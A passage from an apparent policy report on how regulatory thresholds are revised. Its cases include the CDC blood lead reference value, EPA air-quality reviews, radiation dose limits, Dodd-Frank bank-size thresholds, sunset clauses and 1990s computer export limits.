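The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, advises on how much lead in a child's blood should prompt follow-up. *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, by Ruckart, Jones and colleagues, lists the values since 1960. They fell in steps from 60 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) to 10 in 1991, as research found harm at lower levels. The CDC called 10 µg/dL a "level of concern" and kept it for 21 years.

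By 2012 the figure had two problems. Fewer than 1 percent of young children still exceeded it, according to *Increased Incidence and Altered Risk Demographics of Childhood Lead Poisoning*. Scientists had also found damage well below 10 and could identify no safe level, so there was no point at which concern should begin.

A CDC advisory committee recommended a *reference value* that identifies children with more lead in their blood than almost all others. To set it, the CDC takes the two most recent rounds of a national health survey, weights the results to represent all American children aged one to five, and finds the level that 97.5 percent of them fall below. The committee wanted the agency to repeat this every four years.

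The first calculation gave 5 µg/dL. *CDC Updates Guidelines for Children's Lead Exposure* (Betts, 2012) reports the CDC's estimate that the number of affected children would rise from under 100,000 to 372,979. For these children, the CDC recommends another blood test, checks on their diet and development, and a conversation about where the lead might be coming from. None of this is compulsory, and states choose their own thresholds for action.

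The survey's 2007–2010 rounds measured blood lead in only 1,653 children of the right age. The highest 2.5 percent amounts to about 41 children, so a threshold used across the country depended on measurements from that small group.

### A four-year review that took nine years

The first update was due in 2016, and the CDC came close to completing it. That December, *CDC Considers Lowering Threshold Level for Lead Exposure*, a Reuters report in Scientific American, described plans to lower the value by 30 percent. In January 2017, a board of scientific advisers recommended 3.5 µg/dL. The CDC drafted a public notice and sent it to the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' rules for the White House.

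The value stayed at 5 after the budget office "expressed reservations", according to the Blood Lead Reference Value Workgroup's *Recommendation for a Revised Blood Lead Reference Value* (2021). A new committee set up the workgroup in March 2020 and voted unanimously for 3.5 in May 2021. The CDC adopted that value in October 2021.

Children's lead levels had meanwhile kept falling. The workgroup found that a value of 5 was at about the 99th percentile in survey data from 2013 to 2016, so that threshold identified roughly 1 percent of young children instead of the 2.5 percent the formula was supposed to find.

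The CDC says that national costs should hardly change, because about as many children have at least 3.5 µg/dL now as had at least 5 in 2012. An advantage of using a percentile is that health departments can plan for a steady number of cases. But because of the delay, a department used to about 1 percent of children reaching the threshold in recent years suddenly had two and a half times as many.

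The next update was due in 2025 under the four-year schedule. The value was still 3.5 in November 2026, when Peters (2026) used it as the federal standard of comparison in *Testing a lead take-home intervention in the homes of lead-exposed construction workers*. The CDC now says on its website only that it will update the figure "periodically". The advisory committee closed the workgroup after the 2021 change.

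Recent data show that the value is out of date again. *Eliminating Disparities in Children's Lead Exposure* (Mary Jean Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that lead levels were still falling. The geometric mean was 0.53 µg/dL in 2021–2023, according to the University of Pennsylvania, down from 0.83 in 2011–2016. If the highest levels fell roughly in proportion, the 97.5th percentile is now between 2 and 3 µg/dL.

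Clinics might not be able to use such a number. In 2021 the only device approved for testing a child's blood on the spot could not measure less than 3.3 µg/dL. Finger-prick samples also pick up lead from the skin, and the workgroup cites a Minnesota study in which 60 percent of finger-prick results above 5 µg/dL were false positives. The formula does not factor in what clinics can measure, so someone still has to check each number it produces before that number becomes a threshold.

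### What each formula holds constant

| Type of threshold | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | The number itself | Its real value, the share of cases covered, the harm it stands for |
| Index of prices or income | Purchasing power, or size relative to the economy | The share of cases covered, the harm it stands for |
| Percentile | The share of cases covered | The number, the harm it stands for |

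Every row includes "the harm it stands for". A fixed number keeps the level of harm constant only if it measures the harm closely and the science doesn't change. Lead in blood nearly meets the first condition, but the science on its effects has changed several times since 1960.

Because the reference value is a percentile, 2.5 percent of children are above it whether blood lead levels are high or low overall. If every child's blood lead fell by half, the value would also fall by half, and the same children would be above it. If a contaminated product doubled every child's blood lead, the value would double too, and the share of children above it would not change even though all of them would be in much greater danger.

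The workgroup had an answer to the second case. It recommended that the CDC lower the value whenever the percentile falls but never raise it:

new value = the smaller of the old value and the latest 97.5th percentile

With this rule, a national rise in lead levels would put more than 2.5 percent of children above the line, as it should. In all other cases, the formula would still hold the caseload constant.

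Falling levels are more controversial, because some children will always be at or above a percentile cutoff. The National Center for Healthy Housing (2025), a non-profit group, says that more than 500,000 American children are at or above the reference value. The definition alone would produce roughly that number, so the figure is weak evidence of how much lead children are exposed to.

Paulson and Brown (2019), in *The CDC blood lead reference value for children*, argue that a statistic like this should not decide which children get individual follow-up. They point out that home visits and inspections reduce the lead in a house but have not reduced it in the blood of children who already have high levels. Laboratory tests were also too imprecise, because federal accuracy standards then allowed an error of 4 µg/dL either way, so a reading of 4 could come from a true level anywhere from 0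 to 8. They would rather spend the money on removing lead from homes before children are exposed, and use the reference value only to measure progress.

Gottesfeld and Cory-Slechta (2019) replied in a letter to the editor that prevention cannot replace finding the most exposed children, and that parents who never hear about a high result cannot take precautions. Their argument is the stronger one for the CDC's recommendations. A second blood test and advice on diet cost little, and since no level is known to be safe, a result at the 98th percentile is still a reason for concern even though levels used to be higher. Paulson and Brown's objection is much stronger where a state uses the same number to order expensive work on a house. It would also be stronger for a substance with a safe dose, because once everyone was below that dose, the percentile would still flag 2.5 percent of children for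 no reason.

The percentile also has to be chosen. Germany uses the 95th, with separate values for boys and girls. *Blood lead levels in children and soil lead contamination* reports that the current German values for ages three to ten are equivalent to 1.9 µg/dL for girls and 2.2 µg/dL for boys. A girl of that age with 2.5 µg/dL is above the German threshold but well below the one used in the United States. Neither country has evidence that its percentile is the right one.

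### Where the data come from

Any formula stops working if nobody collects the data. The reference value depends on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which sends mobile clinics around the country to examine a sample of the population. The survey suspended its fieldwork in March 2020 because of the pandemic, leaving one of its two-year rounds incomplete. According to NHANES documents, the next round, in 2021–2023, was designed differently and did not deliberately include extra children from poorer or minority families. HealthDay (2026) reports that small samples in recent rounds limited what Brown and colleagues could analyse.

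In April 2025 the government laid off the staff of the CDC's lead programme, though it reversed many of the agency's environmental health layoffs that June. In October it dismissed the branch that plans the NHANES survey, then reinstated it after protests from nutrition scientists and unions, according to NutraIngredients' *HHS brings back NHANES staff for public health* (2025). The survey is still running, and examined people in Manhattan last summer (Columbia University, 2026). But a government can freeze a threshold like this by cutting a research budget, without announcing a decision about lead.

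GNP is a safer choice for indexing a merger threshold because a government is unlikely to stop publishing it. Banks, investors and the Treasury all rely on the national accounts.

People may also try to influence the data. No company can move American GNP, and the CDC itself chooses the children in its survey, so both formulas are hard to manipulate from outside. But a government can manipulate its own statistics. From 2007, Argentina published inflation figures far below those of independent economists. This saved it money because payments on some of its bonds rose with the official index.

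A relative threshold is easiest to manipulate when it depends on what companies report about themselves. Suppose a law covers the ten largest chemical plants, and the tenth makes 100 tonnes a year while the eleventh makes 98. The owner of the tenth can cut output to 97, or merely report 97, and the duties pass to the eleventh plant even though its output hasn't changed. The same could happen with a law that covered only the largest AI training runs. Companies also can't tell in advance whether they will be covered, because that depends on what their competitors do. The CDC avoids this uncertainty by publishing a number and keeping it until the next update, and the FTC gives a month's notice.

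### Whether a flawed formula beats no formula

The usual defence of an imperfect formula is that without one the threshold would be neglected, as the unindexed $10,000 cash report has been. The merger threshold supports this. Indexing it to consumer prices would have given $87 million for 2026, and indexing it to share prices would have given about $325 million. The actual figure, indexed to GNP, is $134 million, which is proportionally closer to both than the original $50 million is. An index based on the wrong series can still do better than no adjustment, as long as the right threshold is moving in the same direction.

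That condition doesn't always hold. Ten tons of mercury are as poisonous in a rich country as in a poor one, so a limit on mercury emissions that rose with national income would become steadily less protective. Someone who worries mainly about small local monopolies could make the same objection to indexing the merger threshold, and might prefer to have left it at $50 million.

The lead record supports the defence much less. The CDC and its predecessors lowered their threshold four times between 1970 and 1991 without a formula, and the CDC has lowered it once since adopting the percentile formula in 2012. Perhaps the fairest comparison is with the 21 years the threshold stayed at 10 µg/dL. The nine-year wait under the formula was shorter than that, but it would be hard to argue that the percentile made revision faster.

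The FTC, by contrast, has adjusted its merger threshold every year since 2005, 22 times in all. A statute requires the adjustment, which takes one multiplication with figures that another agency has already published. Only this threshold updates automatically. The four-year update for lead was a committee's recommendation, and each new value had to pass review by advisers, agency lawyers or the White House before it could take effect.

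Indexation also shifts the burden of persuasion. For the cash report threshold, which is not indexed, that burden falls on the banks. The merger threshold will keep rising with the economy unless Congress changes it, so anyone who wants the FTC to be notified of smaller mergers has to persuade Congress.

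## Revision by scheduled review, expert bodies and crisis

A formula can keep a number in step with prices or incomes, but it can't take account of a new study or a bank failure. For that, somebody has to look at the number again and decide whether it is still right. This can come about in several ways:

| | Who starts it | Who decides | Evidence needed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The agency, by a date in the statute | Usually the agency | A new assessment of the science | The old number stays, but outsiders may be able to sue |
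| Expert body | The experts | Each government that receives the advice | Enough to persuade the experts, then whatever national law demands | The old number stays |
| Crisis or political campaign | Anyone who can get the attention of lawmakers | The legislature or the agency | For a legislature, none | The old number stays |
| Expiry date | Supporters of the rule, before the date | Usually the legislature | For a legislature, none | The rule lapses |

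### The five-year review of air-quality standards

The 1977 law that fixed the 250-ton permit limit also created the best-developed scheduled review in American regulation. Every five years, the EPA must review each of its national limits on the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. According to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), Congress added this requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate bills.

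A review has four steps:

1. EPA scientists compile the evidence on what the pollutant does to people at different concentrations.
2. An independent group of experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks that work and recommends keeping or changing the limit.
3. The head of the EPA, called the administrator, proposes a decision and invites public comment.
4. The administrator makes the final decision and has to explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

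The limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the EPA may not consider cost when setting it. Cost matters later, when states plan how to meet the limit. The EPA therefore avoids the hardest part of the proof OSHA needs for a workplace limit. Courts also defer heavily to the EPA's reading of the science. These two advantages probably explain more of the difference between the agencies' records than the five-year deadline does.

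The EPA usually misses the deadline. It completed reviews of its limits on airborne particles in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, on average more than eight years apart, and lawsuits set the dates of the 1997, 2006 and 2012 reviews. The lead limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, set in 1978, stayed in place for thirty years, until the EPA made it ten times stricter after a court-ordered review.

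Even so, the deadline has been useful, because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue when the EPA misses it. A judge needs no expertise in lead to see that a date has passed, and can order the agency to decide by a new one, but cannot tell it which number to choose. Reviews that end in a recommendation to lawmakers, such as the yearly one in California's AI law, are weaker in this respect, because nobody can sue a legislature for ignoring advice.

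McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer cycle might be adequate because the science and the policy review move slowly. If the agency had met a ten-year deadline, it would have made about as many decisions on particles as it did while missing the five-year one. But lawsuits start only after a deadline has passed, so a longer deadline might just have led to longer delays.

### Fine particles, 2020 to 2026

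Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can get deep into the lungs. In December 2020 the EPA kept its annual limit for them at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Some members of its advisory committee thought the studies linking fine particles to early deaths were too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to harm in places where concentrations were already below the limit. The administrator noted that the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5, which is above the limit. That was a weak argument for a limit with a margin of safety, because some of the studies could still have found harm at much lower concentrations.

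A new administration took office a month later. It dismissed the whole committee, appointed another and added recent studies to the evidence. The new committee unanimously judged that 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11. In 2024 the EPA chose 9, the middle of the majority's range. It expected the change to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. The new studies explain part of the shift from 12 to 9, but the choice of experts and administrator evidently mattered too.

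Industry groups and about 24 states sued, and the next administration sided with them. The EPA first said it would write a replacement rule, but in November 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down the limit instead. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees this as part of a wider effort to undo rules without the normal procedure for changing them.

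The legal dispute was about whether the EPA could act between scheduled reviews. The Act requires a "thorough review" every five years and allows the agency to revise a limit earlier. The EPA now argued that an early revision also needs a thorough review, and conceded that it had not done one. The D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected that reading in June in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The court called the five-year review an "action-forcing device", meant to keep limits from falling too far behind the science. If every early revision needed a full review, the agency could not respond promptly to new findings.

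The same need for evidence that kept OSHA's old limits in place made this new limit harder to reverse. To return to 12 through the normal process, the EPA would have had to publish a scientific case against its own committee's unanimous advice.

The new limit has had little practical effect so far. The EPA must first name the areas that exceed it, and their states must then plan how to clean up the air. The agency missed the February 2026 deadline for naming them, and 17 organisations sued. According to Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules* (2026), 73 counties had air above the limit as of June. In July a federal judge gave the EPA until 6 February 2027 to name the areas. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency has since told the states how it plans to choose them, but also said it doesn't think anyone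 should implement the limit.

Opponents have also petitioned the Supreme Court. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that the EPA based the 2024 limit on a deliberately narrow selection of studies. The US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups filed their own petition in August (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The limit stays in force unless the Court takes the case and overturns it.

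### Why few programmes adapt by plan

McCray and colleagues looked for other American programmes that work like the air-quality reviews. They use the term *planned adaptation* for a programme that commits in advance to reconsidering a rule and gathers new evidence for that review. They compiled a list of 32 federal initiatives from an earlier survey and from examples suggested by lawyers and officials. Only five met this definition: the air-quality reviews, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, nutrition standards for people, and nutrition standards for animals.

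The researchers excluded more than half of the 32 initiatives because they could not confirm that these had happened and had changed rules in substance. Six of those excluded were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies changed rules without checking how the old ones had worked, while others studied their rules but did not revise them. The highway safety agency, for example, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result.

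The share of all rules that adapt by plan is probably much smaller than five in 32, because the list consists of initiatives that somebody thought worth mentioning.

Agencies have reasons to avoid reopening their rules. A company may resist spending money to comply with a rule that might soon change, and an agency that reverses itself can look weak. Officials also told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. More surprisingly, the groups that challenge a rule in court rarely campaign for regular reviews of it. The researchers suggest that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear being outspent if they have to contest the same rule every few years.

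So the pressure has usually come from outside. Congress, not the EPA, created the air-quality reviews. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, Congress also made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, independent of the transport department. The Board investigates when an accident happens rather than on a fixed date, but it keeps staff ready in advance. By 2010 it had made more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had carried out over 80 percent of them.

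In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. This makes it harder to distort the science to suit a decision, but the choice of experts can still be political, as the particle limit shows.

A scheduled review also gives researchers a reason to study an existing rule, because somebody will soon use the results. Congress funded a ten-year research programme on particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. Earlier studies had already led the EPA to change what it measured, from total airborne dust to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5. Indexing the old dust limit could not have shown that the EPA needed to measure something other than total dust, because an index only moves the limit up or down.

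Scheduled reviews depend on continued funding. Scientists revised the human nutrition standards about every five years while the National Institutes of Health provided steady funding. After that funding ended in 1995, each review needed its own sponsors, and the one on vitamin D and calcium needed money from nine government agencies.

### Radiation limits and the experts who set them

Committees of scientists have recommended radiation dose limits for workers for about ninety years. They can start a revision whenever they think the evidence justifies one, but governments decide whether to adopt it.

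In the 1920s the physicist Arthur Mutscheller visited X-ray departments whose staff seemed healthy and estimated how much radiation they received. He proposed a "tolerance dose", a level the body could supposedly bear indefinitely, of one hundredth of the skin-reddening dose per month. In 1934 an American committee set the tolerance dose at 0.1 roentgen a day and an international committee set it at 0.2. The committees had much the same data, and their figures differed largely because of rounding.

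Later committees expressed doses in sieverts, a unit that adjusts for how much damage each kind of radiation does. A person in the United States receives about 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural sources.

| Recommendation for workers | Approximate limit, mSv a year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US committee, 1934 | 250–300 | X-ray staff at such doses seemed healthy |
| US and international committees, around 1950 | 150 | Fear of inherited damage, for which nobody had found a safe dose |
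| US and international committees, late 1950s | 50 on average | The same fear, as more people worked with radiation |
| International Commission on Radiological Protection, 1990 | 20 on average over five years, at most 50 in any one | Higher estimates of cancer risk from atomic-bomb survivors |

The European Union adopted the 1990 recommendation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had spent the 1980s writing a rule based on the international commission's previous advice, and in 1991 it issued that rule, with a limit of 50 mSv. In 2012 NRC staff proposed starting work on a lower limit, but the commissioners voted against it.

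The difference between 20 and 50 mSv a year is large when calculated over a working life. The international commission estimated in 1990 that each 1,000 mSv gives a worker about a 4 percent chance of dying from a resulting cancer. A worker who received 50 mSv every year for 45 years would accumulate 2,250 mSv and a 9 percent risk. At 20 mSv a year, the risk would be 3.6 percent. Both risks are far above the one death in a thousand that OSHA treats as significant.

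But hardly anyone receives such doses. American workers with a measurable dose average between 1 and 2 mSv a year. One reason is that US rules also require employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). As equipment and practices improved, employers had to reduce doses further even though the limit stayed the same. A flexible duty that applies below a numeric limit therefore reduces the harm done when the limit becomes outdated.

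### The linear no-threshold model

ALARA makes sense if even small doses carry some risk. The *linear no-threshold model* assumes that they do, and that the risk is proportional to the dose:

extra cancer risk = k × dose

Here k is a constant estimated mostly from people who received larger doses. Halving the dose halves the risk, and only a dose of zero has no risk.

Supporters point out that a single particle or ray can break both strands of a cell's DNA, and that cells sometimes repair such breaks wrongly. The best direct evidence comes from a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and the increase per unit of dose was no smaller among workers whose total dose was below about 100 mSv. The model is also convenient for regulators, who can add up doses from different years and employers without knowing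 when a worker received them.

Critics reply that cells repair most damage when a dose arrives slowly, so risks estimated from atomic bomb survivors may not apply to people exposed to small doses over a career. Parts of Kerala in India have unusually high natural radiation, and researchers have not found more cancer there. Critics also object to multiplying a tiny risk by millions of people to predict thousands of deaths, a practice the international commission itself warns against. If small doses are harmless, money spent on reducing them is wasted, and fear of them can cause harm, as when officials evacuate frail hospital patients after an accident.

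Direct observation is unlikely to settle the question at the lowest doses. The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that 100 mSv would cause about one extra cancer per 100 people, of whom 42 would get cancer anyway. A simple study would need about 38,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people to detect that difference reliably. At 10 mSv the expected difference is a tenth as large, so the study would need a hundred times as many people, or 3.8 million in each group. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that it is much harder at low doses to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

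The worker study makes a safe lifetime total near 100 mSv hard to believe, and a worker at the American limit would reach that total in two years. The critics' case is much stronger for doses of a few millisieverts, where the evidence fits either view. For those doses the model is a convention, like the toxicologists' factor of 100, and the practical question is how much to spend on a risk that may not exist.

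### The 2025 order on radiation limits

In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, because it found no convincing evidence for a safe dose. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and to adopt "science-based radiation limits".

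The NRC's July 2026 proposal keeps the dose limits but drops ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Employers would instead have to take specified precautions that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC was still preparing to abandon the principle in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*) and had said it expected to finish the rule within months.

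NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". The change does have that benefit, since under a "reasonably achievable" standard a company designing a new reactor can't know in advance how much shielding an inspector will consider enough. But it also makes the 50 mSv limit more important. The American limit is two and a half times the international one, which mattered little for decades because ALARA kept most doses far below both. Without ALARA, an employer has less reason to reduce a dose of 15 mSv to 5. The NRC expects its remaining rules and industry practice to keep doses down, and this can eventually be checked against records of workers' doses.

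### The bank-size threshold

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to plan for their own orderly failure and undergo yearly stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. Congress did not index the $50 billion figure. Barney Frank, one of the law's two main authors, later said the figure was too low.

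Regional banks argued that they were ordinary lenders whose failure would not endanger the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties, freeing about 25 of the 38 largest banks from some or all of the stricter rules. If the threshold had only kept pace with the American economy since 2010, it would have been about $69 billion. Congress chose to supervise fewer banks strictly, and it did not need a study to do so.

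The law let the Federal Reserve keep applying stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets where it saw a need. In 2019 the Fed chose lighter rules for most of them.

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank, where Frank sat on the board, had about $110 billion in assets and failed that weekend.

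The failures are good evidence against one argument for the 2018 change, that banks below $250 billion could not threaten the financial system. Both banks were well below that size, yet the government judged the danger to the system serious enough to protect all their depositors, including those with balances above the normal insurance limit.

Whether the old threshold would have saved Silicon Valley Bank is much less clear. A Fed review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's top bank supervisor, found that the earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more cash and easily sold assets. It would have been about 9 percent short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors an earlier and clearer warning. But that requirement is based on withdrawals over thirty days, not one, and the Fed's stress tests at the time used scenarios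 with falling interest rates, which would have helped the bank. Supervisors also had 31 unresolved complaints about the bank when it failed, so a shortage of rules was not their only problem. The review attributed the failure to the bank's managers, slow supervisors and the lighter rules. Fed board member Michelle Bowman doubted that the lighter rules were at fault.

In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but they never adopted them. The Fed changed direction after Bowman took over its bank supervision in 2025. It now plans to raise the sizes at which tougher standards begin, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Six banks, including American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business, could face lighter requirements, according to *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements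 for six banks* (Walker, 2026).

Regulators have also become more interested in indexing. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation raised many of the dollar thresholds in its own rules and tied them to consumer prices. The Fed is considering an adjustment every five years for thresholds in rules it alone controls, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. It can't index the $250 billion threshold, which is set by statute, though a Senate bill would index bank thresholds more widely (Williams (2026), *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). Banks would like the agencies to index thresholds to economic growth (Bautzer (2026), *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*).

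For these thresholds, the starting number matters more than the index. The American economy is now a little more than twice as large in dollar terms as in 2010 and about 55 percent larger than in 2018. Indexed to that growth, the original $50 billion threshold would now be a little over $100 billion, and the 2018 threshold would be nearly $390 billion. A bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank would be well above the first and well below the second. Indexing would preserve whichever starting number lawmakers chose, so they should settle the disagreement over the 2018 increase before they add a formula.

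### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a fixed day unless somebody renews it. An ordinary law stays in force if nobody acts. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it, and opponents can end it just by blocking renewal.

In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on the sale of certain semi-automatic rifles and new ammunition magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, but the extension was an amendment to a bill that then failed, so the ban lapsed that September.

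An American chemical security programme lapsed despite wide support. From 2007, sites that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security, and the riskiest sites also had to guard against theft and attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme expired. Two years later Congress had not restored it. The expiry date was meant to make Congress reconsider the programme, but the programme ended without a decision on whether the quantities were right.

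The risk is smaller when the body that has to renew a rule can act easily. Most Australian regulations expire after about ten years, but ministers and agencies can usually remake them without a new act of parliament. This arrangement forces someone to reread the rule without giving every opponent a chance to block it. A busy department can still renew an old number without much thought.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on what expires. In the European Union, the first approval of a pesticide's active ingredient lasts at most ten years. If nobody renews it, the product leaves the market, which protects the public and gives the manufacturer a strong reason to apply on time and supply new safety data. Regulators can extend an approval when a delay isn't the manufacturer's fault, as they did for the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022. Extensions prevent accidental bans but also reduce the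 pressure on regulators to finish their reviews.

A legislature can let a threshold expire without leaving a gap in protection by specifying in advance the number that will replace it. The law on cash reports, for example, could say that the $10,000 threshold will become $30,000 in five years unless the Treasury publishes reasons for a different figure. Banks would then benefit from delay, and investigators who want a lower threshold would have to make their case before the deadline. A fallback of $5,000 would put that burden on the banks instead.

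## Computing-power limits in export control

Computer speeds can double in little more than a year, while evidence about soot or radiation builds up over years. In the 1990s the United States required companies to get a licence to sell computers faster than a set limit to countries such as China and Russia. Between 1994 and 2002 presidents raised that limit seven times, from 195 to 190,000 in the units then used. The limit is the nearest precedent for a legal trigger based on training compute, although it applied to a computer's speed rather than the total computation used to train a model.

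### Counting theoretical operations

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to jointly control exports of the fastest computers. They worked from a list of about ten named machines and did not publish the terms. Manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart recount in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the US government. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

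MTOPS is the unit of *composite theoretical performance*, a formula that the Western allies had adopted the year before. It estimates from the hardware alone how many operations a computer could perform at best. Calculations with longer numbers count for more, so in the simplest case

score of one processor = operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

The word length is the number of binary digits the processor handles at once. At 64 bits the factor in brackets is 1, and at 32 bits it is two-thirds. A processor that performs 500 million 64-bit operations a second therefore scores 500 MTOPS. Each additional processor sharing the same memory adds three-quarters of its own score, because processors lose some time when they work together. Four such processors score 500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500 = 1,625 MTOPS.

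An official could work out the score from a data sheet without running any software, but this meant that two machines with the same score could perform very differently on a particular military problem.

### Seven increases in eight years

The first two limits in the table come from Goodman and colleagues, and the third comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). The later limits come from official notices, such as the March notice in the Federal Register (2000), which also lists the 1999 limits it replaced.

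| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August) |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

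The first two rows give the thresholds that defined a "supercomputer", which needed special safeguards. The figures from 1996 onward are the limits for unlicensed sales to countries of concern.

The 1991 limit was out of date within two years. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked for a higher limit because the company's workstations, which were used to make the special effects in *Jurassic Park*, now counted as supercomputers.

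From 1994 to 2002 the limit grew by an average of 83 percent a year, doubling about every 14 months, though it rose in sudden jumps after long waits. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, but the government kept choosing each number separately. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until the industry was angry enough to force one.

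### The two-bound test

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method that officials could repeat every year. They argued that a limit makes sense only if some dangerous uses need very fast computers, some hostile countries could carry out those uses, and the government can keep such computers from those countries.

From this they derived two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile country can get anyway, either by making it or by buying a model too common to track. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding dangerous use that is still out of reach. A sensible limit lies between them:

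fastest uncontrollable computer ≤ limit < speed needed for the next dangerous use

For 1995 the study put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS. A group of military uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, needed about 7,000 or more. Any limit from 4,200 to just under 7,000 therefore passed the test. A cautious government would choose the low end to control everything it could, while one that cared more about exports could go almost to 7,000 and lose control of very few additional military uses.

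The study expected the lower bound to rise to 4,800 MTOPS in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. By 1997, no enforceable limit would stop a sensor project that needs 7,000 MTOPS. The government could not enforce a limit of 7,000 because faster machines would be on open sale, and a limit of 8,000 would be enforceable but too high to stop the project. The sensible response is to stop trying to control this use and consider the next group, which began at around 10,000 MTOPS and included detailed weather forecasting for military operations. The limit can then lie between 7,600 and 10,000. If no dangerous use remains above the lower bound, a limit serves no purpose.

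The bounds also converge, because uncontrollable computers get faster and better software reduces the speed a given task requires. Only new uses raise the upper bound. By 1995, the tasks that originally justified the controls, designing basic nuclear weapons and breaking codes, could be done on computers that no one could keep off the market.

The lower bound is the weak point because it rests on the study's assumption that a computer becomes uncontrollable two years after it goes on sale. If that takes only one year, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would already have been going out of date in 1996. GAO complained that the study had no empirical evidence for its claims about controllability and that its thresholds were vague. For example, the study said that tracking might become difficult at 200 machines or at several thousand. The study had also examined what the American military did with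 fast computers, not what China or Russia could do with them. Its main author told GAO that the government did not collect enough data on that.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but weaker reasons to reject the test, which at least specifies what evidence officials should look for. The government did not follow the test consistently. In 1996 it set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the study's estimate of what was controllable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they chose that number.

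Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Many military uses needed fast computers, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that the controls could seriously delay.

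### Congress makes the president wait

The 1996 increase in the limit cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters then had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. Unlicensed machines went to China and Russia, including 17 that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained illegally.

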